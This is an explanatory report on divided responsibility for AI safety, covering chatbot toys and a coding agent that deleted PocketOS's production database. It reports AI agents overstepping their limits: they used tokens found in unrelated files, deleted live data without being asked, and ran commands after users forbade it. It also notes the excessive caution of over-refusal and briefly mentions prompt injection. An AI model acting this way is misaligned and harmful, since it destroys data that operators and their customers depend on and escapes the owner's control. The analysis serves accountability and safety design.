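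Parents had the strongest motive to supervise these toys but often had the worst information. FoloToy advertised a dashboard to "monitor your child's experience", but Murray and colleagues found that it gave parents no information about the child's use of the bear. Parents could enter some background about their child, but this had no clear effect. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. Its paid subscription offered screen-time limits, but these covered only the children's area of the phone app, so the robot kept running past the 30-minute limit the researchers had set.

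A control like that can be worse than none, because a parent who has paid for a time limit and set it has good reason to think the robot will stop, and less reason to check. Curio did better by providing full and reasonably accurate transcripts, but parents have to read them, and none of the toys alerted parents when a sensitive subject came up. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, advises parents not to rely on the toys' apps and to watch and talk to their children instead. This is sound advice for families that already have such a toy, but makers sell some of them as a way to keep children busy without a screen.

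### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI replied to both PIRG studies that it enforces its rules. In 2025 it said that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG noted that it was unclear whether toy makers had to use the tools or were using them. In 2026 OpenAI added that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors", and takes action against developers who break the rules. OpenAI thus claimed a part in enforcement, which Landymore leaves out in describing its position as that child safety is the toy makers' responsibility rather than its own. Both OpenAI and the toy makers were supposed to watch for harm, so their responsibilities overlapped.

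As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not act against FoloToy until PIRG had published. Kumma's sexual conversations ran through OpenAI's service, some for as long as an hour, so OpenAI could have found the evidence. Perhaps its classifiers missed the conversations, or flagged them without anyone following up. A third possibility, which fits the sign-up study well, is that nobody had recorded that the account belonged to a toy maker. A calm explanation of bondage may be acceptable in a product for adults, and a classifier cannot determine from the text alone that it is coming from a teddy bear. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI could have had working feedback and still have failed because its process model lacked the fact needed to interpret that feedback.

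OpenAI may have quietly stopped other toy makers whose products never reached shops, so one suspension is weak evidence of how well its monitoring works overall. It is better evidence about the Kumma case, in which OpenAI acted on a warning from PIRG, a consumer group with a small budget for toys. Such warnings come late, because PIRG buys toys that are already on the market, and they cover only the few toys it picks. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes PIRG's suggestion that companies should let outside researchers test their products before release.

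Toy makers in the United States must get third-party testing and certification of toys for children 12 or under, covering physical hazards such as lead, sharp edges and small parts. No equivalent test covers what a toy says. Parents who know that toys undergo safety tests could easily assume that someone has also tested the conversation.

### Later tests

In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) published its own assessment of three toys (Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, another Curio toy). All had safeguards on sensitive subjects, yet 27 percent of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, including material on self-harm and drugs. Testers looking for failures ask harder questions than most children do, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary play goes wrong. Still, it is a reason not to be too reassured by PIRG's first round, in which Miko's and Curio's toys had looked much safer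 than Kumma. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advised against such toys for children under 5 and recommended "extreme caution" to parents of children between 6 and 13.

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and two did badly. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests, but PIRG concluded that any changes the company had made were not enough. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the same weakness OpenAI had described 15 months earlier.

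FoloToy and Alilo received much the same warning from the same group, with opposite results. A toy maker can learn from publicity that its safeguards are failing, but it must still be able and willing to fix them.

### Shops and legislators step in

Model developers and toy makers shared responsibility for controlling the toys, but critics disagreed about whom to press. In December 2025 two senators wrote to the toy makers (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). In March Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, asking why OpenAI would warn that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and also agree to work with Mattel. In November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling the toys until independent tests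 showed that they were safe.

Shops are outside the usual chain from model developer to user, but they have powerful control because they can refuse to sell a toy. The campaigners had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but also gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon at first replied that it requires products to comply with applicable laws, but this did little because no law set a standard for a toy's conversation. By early December it had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and several other brands, according to a list by the campaign group Fairplay, reported in Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon also said that brands must now get approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety requirements, though Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was unclear how the approval would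 work. eBay had not followed, according to Tangermann (2026), *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

Amazon's approval could provide a check before sale, which the model developers' sign-up pages did not. It could also give the other parties one more company to rely on. If Amazon approves a brand because it uses a reputable model, and the model developer trusts the brand to add safeguards, the toy may go on sale without anyone having tested it in a long conversation.

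California adopted a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show what they did to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). For a toy, these duties could fall on the company that trained the model or the one that built the toy, depending on which counts as the "developer". California is also due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to the trade blog Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

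New York has avoided the question of who should add which safeguard by banning the product. Its law forbids making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots in the state for five years, with fines of up to $15,000 a day per violation. The duty falls on toy makers and sellers, whom the state can identify more easily than the model behind a toy. The governor signed the law in November and it takes effect 90 days later, too late for the Christmas season, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

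## The deletion of PocketOS's database by a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so unlike a chatbot toy, it can edit files, run commands on its user's computer and send instructions to online services where the user has an account. On 24 April 2026, one such agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the company hosting the database, carried out the deletion as soon as it received the agent's request.

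Most of the public evidence comes from two companies with reputations to protect. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the day after the deletion in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ over the agent's access token and the backups.

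### From a test environment to the live database

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. Crane gave the following account of what happened next.

1. The agent met a "credential mismatch", which means roughly that a key or password was not the one the system expected.
2. To get past the mismatch, it set about deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
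3. It searched for an API token. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which programs send commands to a service, and a token is a string of characters that serves as the key.
4. It found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services.
5. Using the token, it sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's API accepted the token and obeyed, without asking for confirmation.

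The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's recent backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane had not known this, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

Sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which puts it on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026),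 is dated 27 April, by which time the press had picked up the story.

### The rental firms and the recovery

Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Railway runs them on its own assistant, the Railway Agent. That assistant also holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. Cooper may have meant those evals, but they could not stop another company's agent that called the API directly.

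PocketOS restored its database from its three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

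More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that the recovery had succeeded, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Early reports of permanent loss are out of date, but the firms had spent a weekend on emergency work.

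Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's customer dashboard. Railway also keeps separate copies off site in case of fire or hardware failure. He does not say whether Railway restored the data from the backups or from the off-site copies. A usable copy existed throughout the weekend, while PocketOS believed it had none and Railway could not say whether there was one. Better information on the Friday might have spared the rental firms most of the disruption.

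### Who could have stopped it

The safety constraint was that no person or program may irreversibly delete production data without the owner's approval. In the usual chain, Anthropic was the model developer, Cursor's maker was the application builder, and PocketOS was both operator and end user. The rental firms used PocketOS's software but not the agent. Railway was also outside the chain, although it was the last party that could have stopped the deletion. The AI Incident Database lists Railway's API among the systems involved, but does not list Railway among the companies that developed or deployed the AI.

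| Party | Goal | Means | Process model | Feedback | What it relied on others to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regards risky actions without permission as a fault | Train the model; advise builders and users | Knew the model sometimes used tokens it found; could not know what this one opened | Its own tests and trials before release | Builders and users: tell the model when to stop and ask |
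| Cursor | Advertised guardrails against destroying production systems | Instruct the model; block a command or ask the user first | Unknown, as Cursor has not explained what it assumed | Handles the agent's commands before they run | Probably the model: follow instructions. Customers: keep powerful tokens out of reach |
| Railway | Wants every action to be reversible | Refuse, delay or undo a deletion; limit tokens | Treated a valid token as the owner's approval | Received the request and the token | Customers: choose a narrow token and guard it |
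| PocketOS | Its business depended on the data | Restrict the agent; remove the token; keep other backups | Thought the token only managed domains; did not know how the backups worked | Learned of the deletion only afterwards, though within ten minutes | Cursor and the model: obey its rules. Railway: limit the token and protect the backups |
| Rental firms | Needed their bookings | Keep their own copies of bookings | Did not know of the danger | Missing records on Saturday morning | PocketOS: look after the data |

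Each of the first four parties could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless, so their responsibilities overlapped. None of them checked whether the owner wanted the volume deleted. The nearest thing to a check was the token. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's API has always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a command that changes something. A valid token shows that the sender has access to it. This can stand in for the owner's approval as long as only the owner, or programs the owner wrote, can get the token. PocketOS had left its token where an agent could find it, so a request sent with the token was no longer evidence of what PocketOS wanted.

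### How much the token allowed

Crane complains that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. He says Railway did not warn him of this when he created his token, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers narrower tokens than PocketOS's account token, which covers everything a customer has. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. Customers can also grant specific permissions to outside apps. Abdelwahab concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

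Crane was therefore wrong if he meant that every Railway token covers a whole account. But he may still have been right on the most important point, that no token could manage domains without also being able to delete volumes. The three ordinary kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions none that separates these two permissions. Crane needed to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service. A token limited to the production environment would have let him do that, but might also have let the agent delete the production volume. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database but could not have managed live domains.

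Railway already knew that customers could get permissions wrong. In January 2026 it began letting users log in to other companies' platforms with their Railway accounts. Railway (2026) explained that users previously had to create a token for such a platform and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". The new login did not affect tokens that customers created for their own use.

Other customers besides Crane were unsure too. After the incident, sungkhum opened the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's support forum. One user there called the reach of the command-line tokens "pretty dangerous", and another wished for "scoped API keys", which by Abdelwahab's account already existed. These users had probably just read Crane's post and may have picked up the idea from him, but nobody in the thread corrected them.

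### A delay for people but not for programs

Railway had a safeguard that would have reduced the deletion to a short interruption, but it did not cover the API. From August 2025, customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to restore it with one click. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) explained that a customer might be moving too fast or might have "selected the wrong environment". Deletions through the API remained immediate and final for the next eight months.

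The difference had some logic. A person using a dashboard can click on the wrong thing. The API mostly served scripts, such as the automated pipelines that test and release new code, and these run steps a programmer wrote beforehand. A coding agent uses the same channel as a script but composes its commands as it goes, so it can make the mistakes a hurried person makes. PocketOS's agent may have made the mistake the delay was meant to guard against, since it was working in staging and deleted production data.

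Abdelwahab says Railway "used to be a platform mostly used by engineers", and that the assumptions behind its API are "getting stretched" as agents arrive. This is asynchronous evolution, but Railway partly caused the change by courting these new users. In January, Railway's *Changelog #0272* (2026) announced a package of instructions for coding agents on deploying software on Railway. In Latent Space's *Railway*, an interview from May 2026, Cooper said that the company had "deeply prioritized" agents during the previous six months. It had 35 staff for three million users and was adding about 100,000 users a week. That may help explain why nobody had revisited an old API command that Abdelwahab now calls "legacy".

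The announcement of 23 April, the day before the deletion, promoted a separate server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI tools to services. Crane argues that this server has the same weak permissions as the API. Abdelwahab describes stricter controls, in which customers log in through a browser and choose which projects to open, tokens expire quickly, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. But he goes too far in adding that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. PocketOS's agent called the API directly with a token it had found on disk, and offering a safer alternative to the API would not have prevented that while the token still worked.

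### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a confession and presented it as the agent "on the record", and many headlines used the same framing.

The reply is text that a language model generated when a user asked for an explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that these models write from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and can be sycophantic. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Railway confirms what the agent did, including the token and the command. But the reply is weak evidence of why the agent did it, because the model could have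 produced the same plausible story whether or not a guess about staging had played any part. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent of another coding platform, Replit, generated a similar apology after deleting a customer's data in July 2025 and attributed its actions to panic.

Part of the reply undermines Crane's reading of it. The safety rule it quotes bans "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A sensible person would see that the rule's purpose also covered the deletion, but its wording did not. PocketOS may have had broader rules that Crane did not quote, but judging by the one he did, the agent's instructions were incomplete as well as disobeyed.

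Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in February with Opus 4.6, provides better evidence of how this model behaves when it lacks access to something. It describes two cases from trials among Anthropic's own staff. In one, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model was not logged in. Without asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found someone else's token and used it. In the other, it found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and posted in a public channel from its user's account to get information it needed. Both cases closely resemble the PocketOS case up to the point where the PocketOS agent used the token to delete something.

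Two examples cannot show how often this happens, and Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions. But a customer who had read the document would have known that the agent might actually find and use a token left on disk.

### Instructions to a model and limits outside it

Anthropic wrote that prompting could partly fix the model's tendency to take too much initiative when coding, and it changed its own coding tool, Claude Code, to reduce the problem. Those changes did not apply to Cursor, which another company builds. Anthropic offered advice to other users and developers. Its *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* tells users that the model may act without asking for confirmation, and that anyone who wants to review its actions should "set that expectation upfront". Its *Prompting best practices*, which the company has since updated for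 its newest models, includes sample wording for developers who want the model to hesitate before it changes anything.

Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might destroy a production system. Crane says these failed. He does not say whether PocketOS had them switched on, or whether it had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, so it is hard to tell whether Cursor's safeguard broke or was never active. He also cites an earlier failure from December 2025, when a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

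Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have explained its part in the PocketOS case. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway published its own, and Live Science asked Anthropic for comment but had not received an answer by publication.

Crane's post led to a long argument on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. A commenter called maxbond borrowed a distinction from industrial safety. An administrative control is a rule people are meant to follow, such as a sign telling workers to keep their hands out of a press. An engineering control physically prevents the injury, as a guard over the press does. Prompting is an administrative control, maxbond argued, and an agent can produce the destructive command however carefully its owner has worded the prompt. Crane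 reached much the same view: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

The Replit case supports them. The customer had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives. Newer models and tools have not removed the problem. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss involving Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in the PocketOS case. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, so poor coordination between a model developer and a separate builder cannot be the whole explanation.

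Instructions still make bad commands rarer, and they can cover situations that nobody thought to build a barrier against. A limit outside the model, such as a token that cannot delete storage, covers fewer situations but holds even when the model ignores or misreads its instructions. PocketOS needed at least one such limit on an action that could destroy a business's records in nine seconds, but it had none that it knew of.

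### Was PocketOS alone at fault?

Many programmers thought that Crane was blaming others for his own mistakes. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked, "Why would you ever give your AI agent permission" to delete a volume. PocketOS had kept a powerful, long-lived token in a file without finding out what it could do, and had let an agent work on the same machine. If Railway's website did not prompt users to choose which operations the token should allow, a careful engineer might have concluded that it allowed all of them. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned of the danger. Crane himself lists earlier accidents with Cursor, some of which had been public for months.

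Most of this is fair. PocketOS had the strongest reason to protect the data, and it could have done so on its own by copying the database to another company's servers every night. Crane discusses these choices only briefly. All five of his proposed reforms are for vendors, though he advises Railway's other customers to check their tokens and keep other backups.

The objection is wrong to say "alone", because Railway already had the 48-hour delay and had not applied it to the command the agent used. Railway also admits that its website steered customers towards tokens with too much power. If its chief executive believed that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible", it is harsh to blame a customer for not expecting it. The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, treats the poorly supervised agent as "only one ingredient" among many, which fits the evidence better.

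Abdelwahab says that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent and that their experience varies much more than the platform was designed for. Among three million users, some will store the wrong token or not read the page about backups. Blaming them would still leave the next agent able to run the same command, and it would not help the rental firms, which had no say in how PocketOS kept its tokens.

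### What changed, and what would have worked anyway

Railway fixed the API within days. Deletions through it now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. The agent had used the tool curl to send its command, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Other parties could take some of the measures below, which differ in how much they depend on the model's behaviour.

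| Measure | Who can take it | Does it work whatever the model does? | Position after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay API deletions by 48 hours | Railway | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Done |
| Delay deletion of the backups as well | Railway | Yes, on the same condition | Done |
| Tokens that can change domains but not delete storage | Railway | Yes, if no broader token is within reach | Railway wants scopes "that match the task" but gave no date |
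| Make a token's reach clear to the customer who creates it | Railway | Only if the customer then picks a narrow one | Under review |
| Approval by a person, through a channel the agent cannot use | Railway or Cursor | Yes | Not among Railway's announced changes |
| Backups at another company, under a separate key | PocketOS | Yes, if the agent cannot find the key | Crane advises others to do it |
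| Better instructions for the agent | Anthropic, Cursor, Railway, PocketOS | No | Railway offers agents instructions on how its platform works |

Crane wanted a confirmation step, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing a name would give little protection in an API, since an agent can supply the name as easily as the command. A text message to the owner would work but would halt every legitimate script until somebody answered. A delay lets scripts run as before and leaves time to reverse a mistake. It would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes, but would be less help to a company that deleted an old archive and did not look for it until the following week.

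Abdelwahab writes that with the delay in place "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of the command the agent used on 24 April, but an agent that has the password to a database can empty it without deleting the volume that stores it. Railway's list of updates for 15 May includes point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a widely used database program. This lets a customer restore a database to its state at a chosen moment, so it can also reverse that kind of damage, provided the agent cannot delete the recovery data.

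## What model developers expect of application builders, and what builders report

After PocketOS lost its database, neither Anthropic nor Cursor explained publicly which of them should have stopped the command. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish two kinds of general documents on who is meant to do what. The first, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec, describes how the model should behave, and the company trains the model towards it. The second is a usage policy, which sets rules for customers. The company can enforce these rules by cutting off customers' access.

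### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe three parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators, who include application builders, do not have to justify their product decisions. They may give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain tasks, or have it withhold some information, including which company's model the product runs on. Operators may not have Claude tell someone who sincerely asks that it is human, deceive users in ways that could hurt them, or endanger users' health or safety. Users direct Claude's work within the limits the operator has set.

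The model must refuse to do a few things no matter who instructs it, such as producing child sexual abuse material or giving serious help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers everyone who submits anything to Anthropic's models, from a person chatting on its website to the customers of a company that builds on Claude. All of them count as "users" under the policy, whereas the constitution uses that word only for end users. Some rules apply to everyone, and others only to high-risk uses or to particular products such as consumer chatbots, agents and services for minors.

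The high-risk rules assign most of the work to builders. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a company that uses Claude for recommendations in areas such as medicine, law, credit or employment must have a qualified person review the recommendations, disclose that AI is involved, and maintain independent safety controls. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new version clarifies these requirements for health and finance and adds controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own.

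Anthropic does some of the enforcement itself. It monitors use, blocks some outputs as they are produced, and can warn, restrict or suspend a customer. But the human review it requires happens at the builder's end, after the text has left Anthropic's service. Anthropic may learn from monitoring that a customer asked for medical recommendations, but it cannot tell whether a doctor read them before the patient did. Of the four conditions of control, Anthropic has a goal and a powerful means of enforcing it, but little feedback on whether customers comply.

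### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the division of roles. OpenAI writes the document, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the businesses that build on those models, direct their applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this arrangement a chain of command. It also says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, which the company does not want its models to pursue autonomously.

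The new version also relies more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must handle "situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to what people intend. A builder that forgot to forbid something might therefore get some protection, but how much would be hard to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Builders most need guidance on those cases, where they have to decide whether to add their own filter.

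OpenAI's usage policies also place duties on builders, including the rules on minors that applied to the maker of the Kumma bear. The October 2025 version barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment without human review.

Neither company guarantees that its model will match its published description. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and promise to report the differences in documents such as system cards. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that the company's models did not yet fully reflect it. Both companies also keep some of the detail private. Anthropic may use narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that the public Model Spec may leave things out. A builder can learn from these documents what the developer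 is aiming for, but needs test results to know how often the model falls short.

Developers also change these documents. Anthropic announced its latest usage policy five weeks before it took effect, which gave builders some time to adapt. OpenAI's October revision changed some of the model's default behaviour and removed much of the detailed style guidance. A builder that wrote its instructions and filters around the old defaults would have to test them again.

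### Why developers do not want the model to act as the last safeguard

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to act as if it were the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and operators often have safeguards of their own. Claude may also consider context it cannot verify, such as a user's claim to be a doctor when asking about maximum doses. It should be more careful in consumer products than when someone accesses the bare model through the API, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using a consumer product.

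The main reason is the harm done by refusing too much. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpful answers are never automatically safe, and they list 13 kinds of excessive caution, including refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, adding too many warnings, and giving poor answers to medical or legal questions. If Anthropic trained a model to assume that there were no other safeguards, the model would have to refuse many ordinary questions about drugs, locks or computer viruses because a small share of the people asking mean harm. Most of the people it refused would have had good reasons to ask, and some would have needed the answer.

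The last item on the list is checking in with the user more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. A companion list of things Claude should avoid includes actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even when someone asks for them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made this second kind of mistake. Some builders will want fewer interruptions from the same model that others want no surprises from, and neither group can be sure how Anthropic's training has balanced the two.

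This is a good argument for relaxing the model's restrictions when another safeguard is actually in place. But Claude usually cannot inspect a builder's filters or tell whether a reviewer is reading its output. It has only the builder's instructions, which may describe safeguards that do not work or may not mention safeguards at all. Anthropic is therefore relying on an assumption about what builders usually do, which will be wrong for careless builders.

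Anthropic relies on other parties' safeguards only for lesser harms. A builder is most likely to be the better judge of these, since it knows whether its users are nurses or schoolchildren. The absolute prohibitions do not depend on anybody else's safeguards, and Claude should refuse real help with a biological weapon even if the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

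*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence of what builders do, though it covers only agents and only what companies disclose. From 95 candidates, it selected 30 widely used products that could carry out general tasks with limited supervision, as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as Claude Code, five are mainly agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. The index leaves out products meant only for coding, and it does not include Cursor.

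Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and safety tests. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Under a quarter of the companies replied, and only four provided substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight fields.

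| What the index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety entries left blank for chat products | 42 of 96 (44 percent) |
| Safety entries left blank for browser agents | 24 of 40 (60 percent) |
| Safety entries left blank for business platforms | 69 of 104 (66 percent) |
| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
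| Agents with a system card about the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with no documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |

A system card reports a system's abilities, risks and tests. Cards for the underlying models are more common, but four cover an agent with its tools: those for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies behind all four products train their own models, so none of these cards describes an agent that one company built on another company's model, which is what Cursor's customers were using.

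The index also found that consumer products tend to come with built-in limits, while platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways for customers to set up guardrails but did not describe sandboxing, or running the agent in a closed environment where it can do little damage. Platforms also tend to leave it to the businesses that use them to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic's policy requires this disclosure in high-risk uses, but a platform may pass the duty to a customer that has never read the policy.

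### Accountability fragmentation

Staufer and colleagues use "accountability fragmentation" to describe cases where several companies each control part of an agent and nobody is clearly accountable for the whole. They compare three products. OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model and surrounding software and can see how people use it, so it can coordinate safeguards across all three. Perplexity, whose Comet browser carries out tasks on the web, has direct access to the environment where the agent works. HubSpot sits between OpenAI, whose models its Breeze platform runs on, and business customers, who design agents on the platform by filling in templates.

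HubSpot and its customer both shape the finished Breeze agent, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot examine the model. By default, an agent asks for approval before it acts, but a customer can set it to start automatically, for example when a record changes, and it can then work in the background without approval. OpenAI's tests of the model could not have covered the agent, which did not exist until the customer designed it.

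The researchers therefore warn that a buyer or regulator who reads only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured, because an agent's risks depend on its tools, its memory and how much it may do without asking. They cite Perplexity's Comet as a product with very high autonomy and little published safety information. They found no agent-specific safety evaluations or third-party tests of it, although Perplexity has published research on prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent.

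The index is stronger evidence that control is divided than that nobody is accountable. The researchers read public documents, but a contract between HubSpot and a large customer may specify who must test what. They also did not compare accident rates, so the index cannot show that products with divided control do more harm. OpenAI is both developer and builder, which makes coordination possible but does not ensure it, as Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files showed.

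### Undisclosed tests

A company may have tested its agent even if the index says "None found". The researchers use that label where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that something did not exist. A company may keep results private because they would help attackers or competitors, or may show them only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot is a partial example because it says that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze but has not published the methods or results.

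The scoring also makes some builders look less careful than they are. The index credits only information about the agent itself, so a company that chose a thoroughly tested model gets no credit for the model developer's tests. This rule is reasonable for a study of agents, since one can learn little from chatbot tests about a program that can delete files. But an agent listed with no safety results may still run on a tested model.

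Even so, tests that nobody else sees do little to help the other parties coordinate. A hospital deciding how closely its staff should check an agent's work needs to know what the agent gets wrong, and a model developer deciding how cautious to make its model needs some idea of what builders catch. If the builder keeps its results to itself, both have to guess. The index therefore shows a problem with the parties' process models of one another, whether or not builders ran tests they didn't publish.

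The figures date from the end of 2025, and some of the agents have changed since. The first edition, for 2024, covered more systems in less depth and used different criteria, so comparing the two would not show a reliable trend. Both editions found that developers published little about safety.

### The case for several layers

Engineers answer worries about overlap with the strong argument that no safeguard is perfect and a second one catches some of what the first misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls the company's approach "defense in depth". The company keeps models in closed environments during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public.

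Suppose the model fails to refuse 10 percent of harmful requests and the builder's filter also misses 10 percent. If the two are independent, so that a request that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second, both will miss 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). But if each company puts less effort into its own layer because it is counting on the other, and each layer now misses 40 percent, still independently, both will miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). That is more than the 10 percent that one of the original layers would miss alone.

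| The model misses | The builder's filter misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | No filter | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 40 percent | 10 percent | 4 percent |
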